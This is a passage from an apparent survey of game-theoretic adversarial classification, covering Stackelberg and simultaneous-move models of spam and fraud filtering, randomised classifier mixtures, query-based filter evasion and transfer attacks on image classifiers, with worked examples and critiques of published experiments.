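|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg game with a purely hostile attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 30 | 18 |
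| Stackelberg game with linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Game with simultaneous moves | 16 | 14 |

The first two rows are good evidence that a filter designed for senders who adapt stays accurate longer than one that assumes mail won't change. The results also favour modelling the attacker as having its own goals rather than as purely hostile. They don't show that the order of moves matters. Of the 80 comparisons with the simultaneous-move game, 50 showed no significant difference and the rest split almost evenly. The simultaneous-move game was also significantly better than each of the two ordinary filters 72 times and never worse.

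The counts make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The same 20 trained filters are used in every period, so the 20 results from one collection are not independent. The significance tests measure how much the results vary with the choice of training messages, but with only four collections, they can't measure how much the results would vary between providers or groups of spammers.

Most methods did about equally well on TREC 2007. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to its short time span, since training and test messages that are at most three months apart probably come from nearly the same distribution. A filter gains little from anticipating changes in senders' messages if those messages have barely changed. The other three collections span three to seven years, and on those the game-based filters clearly outperformed the ordinary ones.

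On the provider's mail, the advantage was largest for small training sets and shrank as they grew towards 3,200 messages, while the extra computing time increased. Anticipating the attacker favours small weights, which also protect a filter from overfitting when data are scarce. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reduced overfitting rather than from anticipating spammers' behaviour.

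### Emails and reviews over many years

In 2024, Benfield and colleagues ran a longer test on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and 3,185,845 genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each dataset and tested on the rest year by year. During training, the simulated attacker added its own spam or fake reviews, equal to 5% to 25% of those already in the training set.

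They also replaced the F-measure with P4, because the F-measure can give a useless filter a high score. If 90% of messages are spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.95. Its P4 is 0 because it gets no legitimate message right.

On email, ordinary logistic regression performed steadily worse over the years. The pessimistic filter was generally worse than logistic regression up to 2001 and noticeably better in later years. On reviews, it did no better than logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 but consistently better afterwards. The filter does worse on early email because it prepares for mail that senders have not yet written. A provider that retrains every few months might get these weaker early results each time and never reach the years in which the filter does better.

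The comparison with the 2011 Stackelberg model is less clear. On email, the newer model beat it in every year from 2003 with at least one of the seven amounts of simulated spam that Benfield and colleagues tried. On reviews, the older model was better from 2004 to 2006 and the newer one from 2012 to 2014, whatever the amount. In the years between, the newer model matched or beat the older one with at least one amount. A provider training its filter at the outset would not know which amount to choose, although 5% and 7.5% usually worked best and large amounts usually did badly.

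The same problem arises with the attacker's starting point. Benfield and colleagues tried five random samples of real messages as starting points, and the resulting filters performed differently on later mail. They recommend trying many starting points, but a provider has to choose one before the mail that would identify the best one exists. Their results show what the method can achieve with a good choice, which may be better than a provider should expect.

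### What later mail can show

All these experiments use later messages to represent the attacker's response to the filter being tested, but the senders never encountered that filter. They were responding, if at all, to the filters in use at the time. The tests are still informative to the extent that those filters resembled the tested ones, since both would often have flagged the same words.

Mail also changes because spammers advertise new products, legitimate senders start new newsletters, and people write about different things. A filter can classify later mail more accurately because it predicted how spammers would evade it, or because it relies less on any particular word.

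Cao and colleagues' spam experiment suggests that the second explanation matters a great deal. They trained filters on one of four public email collections and tested them on the other three and on unseen mail from the training collection. Nobody who wrote the messages in one collection was responding to a filter trained on another. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the four collections, in percent, using whichever of the two losses did better for that method.

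| Training collection | Pessimistic game, SiPBA | Stackelberg game, older solver | Ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| TREC 2007 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 57.7 |
| Enron | 77.4 | 76.8 | 72.3 |
| LingSpam | 75.0 | 72.9 | 57.1 |

The game-based filters beat the ordinary ones by up to 19 points, although there was no strategic response to anticipate. The largest gains came where the ordinary filter had failed completely. After training on TREC 2007, the ordinary filter classified only 16.6% of the LingSpam messages correctly. This is exactly the share of spam in that collection, so the filter must have blocked nearly everything. The better of the two SiPBA filters reached 64.6%, which is still below the 83.4% that a filter would get by letting every message through.

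SiPBA itself made little difference on three of the four training collections, and on TREC 2007 the older solver did better. The two versions also differ in more than their solver. The SiPBA version penalizes the attacker only for changes along the 100 main directions of variation in the mail, whereas the older version penalizes every change.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of anticipating spammers. To do that, a provider would have to run a Stackelberg filter and an ordinary one on separate groups of accounts and compare how the spam sent to each group changed. The experiments also kept every filter fixed throughout, so they do not show whether a Stackelberg filter beats an ordinary one that the provider retrains regularly.

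### Card fraud

These models penalize the spammer for moving away from an original input, but such a penalty has little meaning in card fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which develops a reinforcement learning attack on fraud detectors, points out that a fraudulent payment does not have to look unchanged to a person, because investigators see only the most suspicious transactions. A thief also has no original transaction to stay close to, and most thieves seem to ignore the cardholder's earlier spending.

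Thieves also can't alter the fixed features of a card, and they can rarely reconstruct the summaries of past activity on the card and the payment terminal that detectors use. They can't learn what a detector blocks without submitting transactions for it to evaluate.

A more natural cost for a thief is the money given up by stealing less. Suppose a detector blocks 60% of fraudulent €500 payments and 10% of fraudulent €100 payments. A thief can expect €200 from the larger payment and €90 from the smaller one, so the thief chooses the larger. To make the smaller payment more attractive, the detector would have to block more than 82% of the fraudulent €500 payments. This would also block more honest customers, so the best policy depends on the cost of a false alarm.

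*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) computes a policy of this kind from a data set of 284,807 card transactions. The defender chooses a probability of flagging each transaction, and the policy flags fewer transactions as the penalty for false alarms rises. But the experiment replaces every recorded fraud with a simulated attacker that adapts as the theory predicts. The real data only cover honest customers' spending, so the result can't show whether real thieves would adapt this way.

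A bank also would not know the thief's payoffs exactly. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018), which uses fraud detection as its motivating example, calls it unrealistic in security to assume that both players know each other's payoffs. If the thief in the bank example also lost €100 whenever the detector blocked a payment, the thief would expect €140 from the larger payment and €80 from the smaller one. The detector would then need to block only about 70% of the larger payments to make the smaller one more attractive. A bank that left out this loss would block more honest customers than necessary.

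## Who moves first, and when it helps or hurts

In the spam tests of 2011, filters derived from the Stackelberg game did about as well as those derived from the simultaneous-move game. The order of moves matters far more in other games, such as the small one below, where it changes the defender's error rate from 20% to 90%.

### Moving first in a zero-sum game

Let L(θ, a) be the defender's loss when it deploys model θ and the attacker uses attack a. If the defender moves first, its loss is the min-max value. If the attacker moves first, the defender can fit its model to a known attack, and its loss is the max-min value, with the two operations swapped. For any model θ₀ and any attack a₀,

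minimum over θ of L(θ, a₀) ≤ L(θ₀, a₀) ≤ maximum over a of L(θ₀, a).

The left side doesn't depend on θ₀ and the right side doesn't depend on a₀. Choosing the a₀ that makes the left side largest and the θ₀ that makes the right side smallest gives

maximum over a of the minimum over θ of L ≤ minimum over θ of the maximum over a of L.

So in a zero-sum game with pure strategies, neither player ever does better by moving first than by moving second.

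Suppose a provider has two classifiers and a spammer has two attacks, each built to defeat one of the classifiers. The table gives the provider's error rate.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Classifier B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The provider's error rate is 0.9 if it moves first, because the spammer picks the matching attack, and 0.2 if it moves second. With simultaneous moves there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, since one player would always want to switch. But if the provider tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier for each message and keeps the result hidden, either attack produces an error rate of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. Uneven odds are worse for the provider because, for example, if it used classifier A 60% of the time, attack 1 would raise the error rate to 0.62.

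As in the earlier scanning game, the provider can announce the odds and still be the leader, as long as it hides the result of each toss. A spammer who sees the result before choosing an attack brings the error rate back to 0.9. The same happens if the provider tosses the coin once and runs the chosen classifier for a year, because the spammer has time to find out which one it is. If a spammer can keep resending the same altered message, it will eventually reach the classifier it was built to fool, and at least 90% of such messages will get through.

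Mixing also helps only to the extent that attacks on one classifier fail against the other. If the mismatched attacks caused an error rate of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the coin flip would reduce the provider's error rate only from 0.9 to 0.85.

A spammer who has to move first faces the same problem in reverse, causing an error rate of 0.2 with a known attack but guaranteeing 0.55 by choosing the attack with a hidden coin toss. Once both players can randomise, the order of moves no longer matters here, because whichever player leads can secure 0.55 and the follower can't improve on it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies.

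Gao and colleagues proved that, for neural networks, the defender's loss is at least as high when the defender moves first as when the attacker does. They also compared both games with one in which the players move simultaneously, the only game where they let the players randomise. They proved that the defender's loss in this game is no lower than when the attacker leads and no higher than when the defender leads, which agrees with the inequality above. In their introduction, however, they describe the loss as lowest in the simultaneous game, which conflicts with their proof.

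They also give a two-by-two game in which the defender's loss is different for each order of play. For one value of the game's free parameter, and with 1 added to every entry so that the losses can be read as error rates, the defender's first option has error rates of 1 and 0.5 against the two attacks, and its second has error rates of 0 and 1. The defender's error rate is 1 if it moves first, 0.67 if both players randomise and move simultaneously, and 0.5 if the attacker moves first.

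### Why a pure equilibrium can fail to exist

A real defender can choose from far more than two classifiers, but there may still be no single one that is stable against attack. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that one broad class of games has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In these games, the defender can use any classifier that takes its label from the sign of a continuous function. The attacker can move each input by up to ε, gains from errors, and incurs a small penalty, either for each input it changes or for the distance it moves them.

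For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, the classifier labels those above 0 positive, and ε = 1. The attacker leaves alone inputs more than 1 from the boundary, which it can't push across, and inputs the classifier already gets wrong. It moves the positive inputs between 0 and 1 to the other side. Only negative inputs are then left between 0 and 1, so the defender's best response is to label that range negative. But the old attack is no longer the best one against this new classifier.

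This argument depends on the penalty, because an equilibrium can exist if the attacker isn't penalised for useless changes. Suppose the positive inputs form a bell curve around 2 and the negative ones an identical curve around −2, and the attacker moves every input by 1 towards the boundary at 0. The curves are now centred on 1 and −1, the best boundary is still 0, and neither player gains by changing strategy. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found for linear classifiers similarly depends on the attacker's indifference. Their attacker shifts weak features that the model ignores, and would stop if there were even a tiny penalty for shifting them.

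When the defender moves first, its best commitment is a classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues proved that one exists for networks of fixed structure with bounded parameters. Such a classifier can exist even when the game has no equilibrium, meaning that the defender would always like to change its classifier after seeing the attack. Pinot and colleagues' conclusion that no deterministic classifier ensures optimal robustness against every attack therefore goes too far for a defender who moves first.

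A second theorem in the 2020 paper shows that mixing any single classifier with a suitable second one gives a strictly lower worst-case loss than using the first alone. The second classifier is trained to be the best response to the attacker's best response to the first. The mixture draws one of the two at random for each input, and it must draw the first often enough, which always means more than half the time. A majority vote among several classifiers is not a mixture in this sense. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so it is a pure strategy.

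Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They trained the first network adversarially and the second normally on images altered to fool the first. The mixture used the first network with probability 0.8. They reported 55% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network.

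The 55% seems too high. Suppose the first network in the mixture is as robust as the single network. An attacker who ignores the second network can then reduce the first one's accuracy to 42%. Even if the second network classified all those altered images correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%. There must therefore be a stronger attack than the one used in the experiment. If the strongest attack also fooled the second network every time, accuracy could be as low as 33.6%. The mixture may be either more robust or less robust than the single network.

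### Randomising on both sides

The attacker in that game couldn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which both players can, and the attacker has the usual budget ε and no penalty. The paper proves that the min-max and max-min values are then equal, provided the loss is bounded and doesn't drop suddenly as an input approaches a limit point. The error count meets these conditions for ordinary continuous networks if ties count as errors. Under these conditions, the defender can get as close as it likes to an equilibrium, and can reach one exactly if, for example, it mixes a finite set of networks.

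The attacker gains nothing by randomising against a defender who has committed to a mixture, because for each input some single altered version does at least as much damage as a random choice among altered versions. The attacker needs randomness only when it can't see the mixture first.

The introductory example has three points on a line. Half of all inputs are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. The attacker can move each point by up to 1.

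| Defender's strategy | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | ¼ | 1 |
| Fair coin between the two | ¼ | ¾ |

The coin helps with the inputs at 0, because the attacker has to move such an input left to fool one classifier or right to fool the other, and guesses wrong half the time. Both classifiers still get the inputs at −1 and 1 wrong, because the attacker moves them to 0, where both answer −1. The attacker has to randomise too, because if it always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could drop the classifier that this fools and reduce the error rate to ½.

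The gain in this example depends on which classifiers the defender can choose from. A classifier that always outputs −1 has an error rate of ½ whatever the attacker does, so it beats the coin without any randomness. Meunier and colleagues also note that a single classifier can be optimal when the two classes are far enough apart. Their theorem guarantees that mixing closes the gap between moving first and moving second, but it doesn't determine how much robustness a defender gains over the best single network.

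The experiments suggest the gain is small. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four mid-sized networks and attacked them with a version of APGD adapted to mixtures, using 100 steps and five restarts. Every mixture was just over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long for two networks, eight times for three and twelve times for four. Each figure comes from the better of two runs, and Meunier and colleagues warn against drawing precise conclusions from so few runs.

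Finding the best mixture is hard. The 2021 algorithms with convergence guarantees choose the probabilities for a fixed list of networks, and training the networks at the same time relies on a heuristic. Other general methods for such games must store every strategy either player has used. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by adjusting the networks and their probabilities together. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each network's probability by e^(−η × its loss), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two networks start at 50% each, with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 and η = 1, their probabilities become 62% and 38%. The simulated attacker runs PGD with random noise added to each step, so that it samples from many strong attacks rather than settling on one.

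Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of this process converges to a mixed equilibrium. The working algorithm takes finite steps with a few networks, so the proof supports its design but doesn't guarantee its result. A defender who deploys such a mixture has to keep several networks ready and choose one at random for each input. For a gain of one point, a company might prefer to use the same computation on a single larger network.

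### Games with a pure equilibrium

The defender doesn't need to randomise when its loss is convex in the model's parameters and averaging the parameters of two allowed models gives another allowed model. Under any attack, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average of the two models' losses. For example, let the defender pick a number θ between 0 and 2, let the attacker pick a = 0 or a = 2, and let the loss be (θ − a)². Choosing between θ = 0 and θ = 2 with a fair coin gives an average loss of 2 against either attack, while θ = 1 gives a loss of 1. The attacker still has to randomise, because if the defender knew that a = 2, it would choose θ = 2 and have zero loss.

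Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for deterministic classifiers under these convexity conditions, but they regard the result as narrow. An error count isn't convex. Training usually minimises a smoother surrogate loss instead, but they cite an earlier proof that no convex surrogate is reliable when inputs are under attack. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its parameters either.

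Simultaneous play suits linear spam filters better. Brückner and colleagues kept the same kinds of objectives as in the Stackelberg prediction game, with a penalty λ on the filter's weights and a penalty ρ on changes to messages, but had both players move at once. If both players use a logistic loss and choose from bounded sets, at least one equilibrium in pure strategies always exists. If all messages also count equally, this equilibrium is unique whenever λρ ≥ 1. The penalties limit how strongly each player reacts to the other, so a small change in the filter leads to a small change in the messages. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker may suddenly move an input across the boundary.

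Uniqueness of the equilibrium matters more here than in a Stackelberg game because the attacker can't see the filter, so each player has to work out what a rational opponent would choose. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and colleagues tested the condition by solving the game repeatedly from random starting points with two algorithms. All runs reached the same equilibrium when λρ was at least 1, and also when it was 0.25. When it was much smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

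They also measured how much performance a filter loses when it is trained for an attack that never comes. They trained an ordinary logistic regression filter and its game-based counterpart on 400 emails, then tested each on unaltered mail and on mail that a simulated sender had altered according to the equilibrium. The table gives the F-measure for two of their four collections.

| Collection and filter | Unaltered mail | Altered mail |
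|---|---|---|
| Email provider, ordinary filter | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Email provider, game-based filter | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists, ordinary filter | 0.987 | 0.958 |
| Mailing lists, game-based filter | 0.984 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the game-based filter loses 0.033 if senders don't adapt and gains 0.013 if they do, so it is better on average only if the chance that they adapt is above about 72%. On the mailing lists, a 14% chance is enough. These break-even points apply to senders who play the equilibrium. A sender who had seen the ordinary filter could tailor its changes to that filter and do more damage, which would make the game-based filter worthwhile at a lower chance of adaptation.

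The game-based support vector machine again beat the ordinary one on real email that arrived later. In 80 comparisons with an older method that prepares for a purely hostile attacker who deletes up to 25 words per message, it did significantly better in 24 and worse in 3. Training it took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter.

### When commitment helps

Moving first can be an advantage if the payoffs don't add up to zero. In the earlier game of two filters and two campaigns, an example Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, the defender gets 2 at the Nash equilibrium and 3 by committing to filter B. Committing to choose the filter by a fair coin flip raises the defender's payoff to 3.5 if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The attacker gets 1 both at the equilibrium and when the defender commits to B, but 0.5 when the defender commits to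 the coin flip.

A defender who leads can commit to its strategy from a pure Nash equilibrium. If the attacker has only one best response to that strategy, the attacker will play its own equilibrium strategy, and both players will get their equilibrium payoffs. The defender therefore does at least as well by leading as it would in that equilibrium, and does better if committing to a different strategy leads to a more favourable response. This guarantee doesn't apply to the game with error rates of 0.9 and 0.2, because that game has no pure equilibrium.

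Prediction games show the advantage too. Take a single spam message whose only feature has the value 1. The defender picks a weight w, the attacker changes the feature to x′, and the payoffs are

U = wx′ − ½w² for the defender, V = −wx′ − ½(x′ − 1)² for the attacker.

The defender wants a high score wx′ and the attacker wants a low one. The defender is penalized for a large w, and the attacker for moving x′ far from its original value. This is the prediction game with linear losses and λ = ρ = 1. The attacker's best response is x′ = 1 − w, and the defender's is w = x′.

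| Order of moves | w | x′ | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.167 | −0.278 |
| Simultaneous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Attacker first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 | −0.333 |

Both players do best when the defender leads. A defender who leads puts a small weight on the feature to discourage the attacker from changing the message. When both move simultaneously, the defender can't influence the attacker this way, so it picks a larger weight, and the attacker changes the message more. An attacker who leads changes the message heavily to make the feature less useful to the defender. The attacker does better this way than with simultaneous moves.

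### Who really leads

In some models of the game, the attacker moves first. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta, 2022) studies such a game for CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and digits that websites use to tell people from programs. The attacker picks one of two attacks on the images. A single-step gradient attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 33%. The classifier then retrains on the altered images until its accuracy exceeds 85%. The game ends there, so the attacker can't respond to the retrained classifier.

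Brückner and Scheffer object to making the attacker the leader. In spam filtering, the filter is already running when senders write their messages. An attacker does move first when it poisons training data, or when it has to commit to its inputs without knowing which model will receive them. Gao and colleagues use the attacker-first game for the second case. Its solution is the set of altered inputs that does the most damage when the defender can respond with any network of a given structure.

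Brückner and colleagues choose the game according to what the players can observe. The Stackelberg game fits an attacker with full information about the model. They say this assumption is usually pessimistic, since email providers and card companies don't publish complete descriptions of their defences. They recommend treating the contest as a repeated simultaneous game if the defender can add each new attack to its training data and update the model.

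How fast each side updates can also decide which one leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) studies people who alter their data to get a better decision from a model, and lets both sides learn over time. It shows that the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. A defender that retrains much faster than the attackers adapt is in effect the follower, even though it deployed its model first.

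Many filters retrain daily, so how often each side responds can make a large difference. In the game with error rates of 0.9 and 0.2, if the spammer changes its attack once every 30 days and the provider switches classifiers the day after, the error rate is 0.9 for one day and 0.2 for the other 29, for an average of 0.22. If the provider switches only once every 30 days and the spammer responds the next day, the average is 0.88. If both respond every day to what the other did the day before, they never settle, as with the alternating training of linear classifiers, and the error rate alternates between 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.55.

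Faster updates aren't always better for the defender. In the game with a single spam message, a provider that always adapts to a patient spammer gets a payoff of 0.056, while one that keeps its filter fixed and lets the spammer adapt gets 0.167. Zrnic and colleagues found other settings in which both sides prefer the defender to follow. They also show that a defender free to choose how often it updates can determine who leads.

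## What the attacker knows about the defence

Moving second helps a player only if they can see the first player's move. The Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker sees the whole model. Real attackers range from people who have a copy of the model to people who have never sent it an input.

### Parameters, queries and stand-ins

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradients that methods such as PGD use. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which may be no more than a label. An attacker with neither kind of access alters inputs to fool a stand-in model, which it has trained or downloaded, and then sends them to the target. These transfer attacks often work because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

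*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) models these levels of access as games. Attackers who have the parameters or can send queries can adapt to the defender's choice, so the defender leads in a Stackelberg game. An attacker with only a stand-in model can't adapt, so the players in effect move simultaneously, even if the defender deployed its model months earlier.

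An attacker with query access initially knows no more than one with a stand-in model, but after enough queries it may know nearly as much as one with the parameters.

### Why defenders assume full knowledge

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should need to be secret. By the same principle, the builder of a classifier should expect attackers to know its design, training method and parameters.

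A classifier has nothing quite like a cryptographic key. If its parameters leak, the provider has to train a new model, which may make many of the same mistakes if it is trained in the same way. The closest equivalent to a key is the secret random choice in a randomised defence, which the provider can make again for every message.

Information can also leak without anyone stealing the model. In 2019 security researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint was putting its filter's scores in message headers, and they used those scores to train a copy of the filter.

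### Learning a filter by querying it

An attacker may be able to find a way past a defence by querying it, without a leak. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered it unrealistic to assume, as Dalvi and colleagues had, that the attacker knows the spam filter perfectly. They asked how many queries an attacker would need to find a good way past one. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it delivers, and an ideal spam message that the attacker wants to change as little as possible.

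Suppose the filter blocks a message if 2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 4, and the attacker's ideal message is (2, 1), which scores 5. The attacker knows neither the weights nor the threshold, but it has a message that the filter delivers. It changes the features of the blocked message to match the delivered one, one at a time, until the filter's decision flips. The last feature it changed must affect the decision. By repeatedly halving the range of possible values for that feature, the attacker finds a message very close to the threshold, such as one near (1.5, 1), which scores exactly 4.

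The attacker then lowers the first feature by 1, giving (0.5, 1), and tests how far it can raise each feature before the filter blocks the message again. It can raise the first by 1 or the second by 2, so the first has twice the weight. If both features are equally hard to change, the easiest attack is to lower the first from 2 to 1.5. Lowd and Meek prove that, for any linear filter with continuous features, this method finds an attack whose difficulty is as close to the minimum as the attacker likes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

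Words are harder for the attacker to work with because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to know which words can affect it. The attacker starts with a message that the filter delivers and lists how it differs from the ideal spam message. It then tries to undo these changes one at a time, or to replace two changes with one, and keeps each step that still gets the message delivered.

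When no such step is left, the message has at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could get through, one of its changes would lower the score by more than some pair of the current changes combined, and the attacker could have replaced that pair with the single change.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could generally change only words from a fixed list. The table covers 1,000 runs for each filter and list.

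| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median ratio to the fewest possible | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

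No attack in the table made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. However, the table leaves out 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the filter's decision.

At one test message per second, 10,000 queries take less than three hours and 261,000 take three days. Fenaux and colleagues consider limits on queries the main countermeasure. If a provider lets each account test 100 messages a day, 10,000 queries take 100 days from one account, but only a day from 100 accounts. The limit works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Frequent retraining may also help by making the attacker's knowledge outdated, a possibility that Lowd and Meek left open. They designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries, so a practical attack could need far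 fewer queries.

### When full knowledge is too pessimistic

Companies keep their filters secret, and a filter designed for an attacker who knows everything can make more errors against one who knows less. Suppose one filter has an error rate of 5% if spammers don't know how it works and 40% if they do, while another has error rates of 15% and 20%. A Stackelberg defender deploys the second. But the first has the lower average error rate if the chance that spammers know the filter is below one in three.

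The choice of assumption makes no difference in some games. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* studies fraud detection as an essentially zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, in which the defender can randomise. It finds that the defender's equilibrium strategy is also its min-max strategy, and points out that a defender who moved first would therefore also choose a min-max strategy.

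In other games, a defender who believes its filter is secret might play its Nash strategy instead. According to Brückner and Scheffer, this is optimal if the equilibrium is unique, the attacker plays its own equilibrium strategy, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter when it chooses its inputs.

The earlier game with a single spam message shows what happens if the attacker doesn't play its equilibrium strategy. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender's weight w and the attacker's altered feature x′ were both 0.5, and the payoffs were 0.125 for the defender and −0.375 for the attacker. If the spammer misjudges and moves the feature to −3, the defender gets −1.625 and the spammer −6.5. Both payoffs keep falling without limit as the feature moves further below −3.

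Suppose the defender and the spammer each get a payoff of 1 from filter A with campaign 1 or filter B with campaign 2, and −10 from the other two combinations. The first two combinations are equilibria. If the defender expects the first equilibrium and the spammer expects the second, they will choose filter A and campaign 2, and each will get −10.

A spammer who can test the filter breaks the secrecy condition, but the damage depends on the game. In the single-message game, a spammer who discovers that w = 0.5 still chooses x′ = 0.5, because that was already its best response. The defender still gets 0.125, although it could have had 0.167 by planning as a leader. The damage is much greater when the defender relies on hidden randomisation, as in the earlier game where a coin toss chose between two classifiers.

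### Guessing whether the target is defended

An attacker without access to the target model may still know whether it is defended, for example by adversarial training. Fenaux and colleagues studied how much knowing this helps. They ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as stand-ins and the other 163 as targets, with the same perturbation budgets as RobustBench.

The table gives the targets' error rates in percent, averaged over the nine attacks. For each data set, the defended stand-in is the defended model with the median robust accuracy.

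| Targets | No attack | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 undefended | 5.98 | 77.41 | 26.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 66 defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 21.28 |
| ImageNet, 68 undefended | 24.22 | 57.43 | 32.38 |
| ImageNet, 17 defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 32.56 |

On average, attackers did better when their stand-in and the target were both defended or both undefended. But two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did better against defended ImageNet models with an undefended stand-in. Another attack, LGV, was very effective against undefended CIFAR-10 models even with a defended stand-in. LGV continues training the stand-in at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect removes much of the stand-in's robustness.

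The defended stand-in's robustness seemed to matter little. In a further test with ten CIFAR-10 stand-ins, the correlations between a stand-in's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten stand-ins, though, a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

These results also suggest that defended models are less safe from transfer attacks than earlier benchmarks implied, because those benchmarks used only undefended stand-ins. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with a defended stand-in added 17.19 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 4.61 for the best attack with an undefended one.

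### What disclosure costs

Attackers gain by matching the target, so a defender might want to hide whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a defended or an undefended model. The table gives the target's percentage error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a multi-step gradient attack designed to transfer between models.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
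|---|---|---|
| Undefended stand-in | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended stand-in | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If both models are defended, for instance, the defender would do better by switching to an undefended one, and the attacker would then switch too. Let q be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The error rate is then

30.01 + 28.15q with an undefended stand-in, and 36.41 − 1.57q with a defended one.

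The defender minimises the larger of these error rates by making them equal, at q = 6.40 / 29.72 = 21.53%. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever stand-in the attacker uses. The same calculation for the attacker gives a 5.28% chance of using an undefended stand-in.

If the defender has to disclose whether its model is defended, the attacker will choose the attack that matches. An undefended model then has an error rate of 58.16% and a defended one 36.41%, so the defender chooses a defended model. Disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 points.

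The disclosing defender does worse because Fenaux and colleagues require it to use a single model rather than randomise. A defender could announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time and still have an error rate of 36.07%, as long as it hid which model handled each image. A defender that always uses a defended model gains nothing from secrecy once attackers guess its choice.

An undefended model helps because it is more accurate on clean images, where its error rate is 4.12 points lower than the defended model's. When the attacker uses a defended stand-in, the attack adds 10.62 points to the undefended model's error rate and 8.07 to the defended model's, but the undefended model's total error rate is still lower.

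How much the defender loses from disclosure therefore depends on how many images the attacker alters, and the game assumes that it alters all of them. If it alters half, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.61 points. If it alters fewer than about 13%, an undefended model is better against either stand-in, and the defender loses nothing from disclosure.

Across the nine attacks and two data sets, disclosing the defence raised the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. The largest increase was for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but VNI-FGSM did more damage on that data set, so an attacker free to choose would have used it instead. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose both the attack and the stand-in, disclosure did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

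Such small differences may not hold up with other models or images. Fenaux and colleagues tested ImageNet models on 5,000 images. With that many images, a single model's error rate of 36% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They report no margins of error for the costs.

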